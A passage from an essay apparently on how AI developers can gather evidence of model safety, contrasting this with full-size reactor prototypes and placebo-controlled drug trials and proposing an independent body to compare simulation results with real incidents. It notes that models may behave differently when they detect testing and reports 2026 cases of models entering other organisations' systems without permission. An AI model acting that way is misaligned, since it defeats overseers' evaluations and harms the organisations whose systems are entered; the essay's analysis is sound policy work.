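But the reactor engineers and the trial committees could get reliable evidence in ways that AI developers cannot. Rickover's engineers built a full-size prototype in the Idaho desert and ran it for as long as a submarine would take to cross the Atlantic. A reactor behaves much the same on land as at sea, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The arrhythmia trial had a placebo group, so the committee could see what would have happened without the drugs. AI developers have no equivalent way to see what would have happened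 in the world without a release.

AI developers do have one advantage over other industries, because they can run the same model through thousands of simulations cheaply and without hurting anyone. But it is hard to know how well those simulations predict what a model will do in real use. The incidents of 2026 offer a first chance to test this. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Someone with access to all three companies' records could check whether the models that behaved worst in simulations also caused the most incidents in real use, after adjusting for how much each was used. NASA took on a comparable job for the aviation regulator in 1976, but no organisation yet does this for AI.
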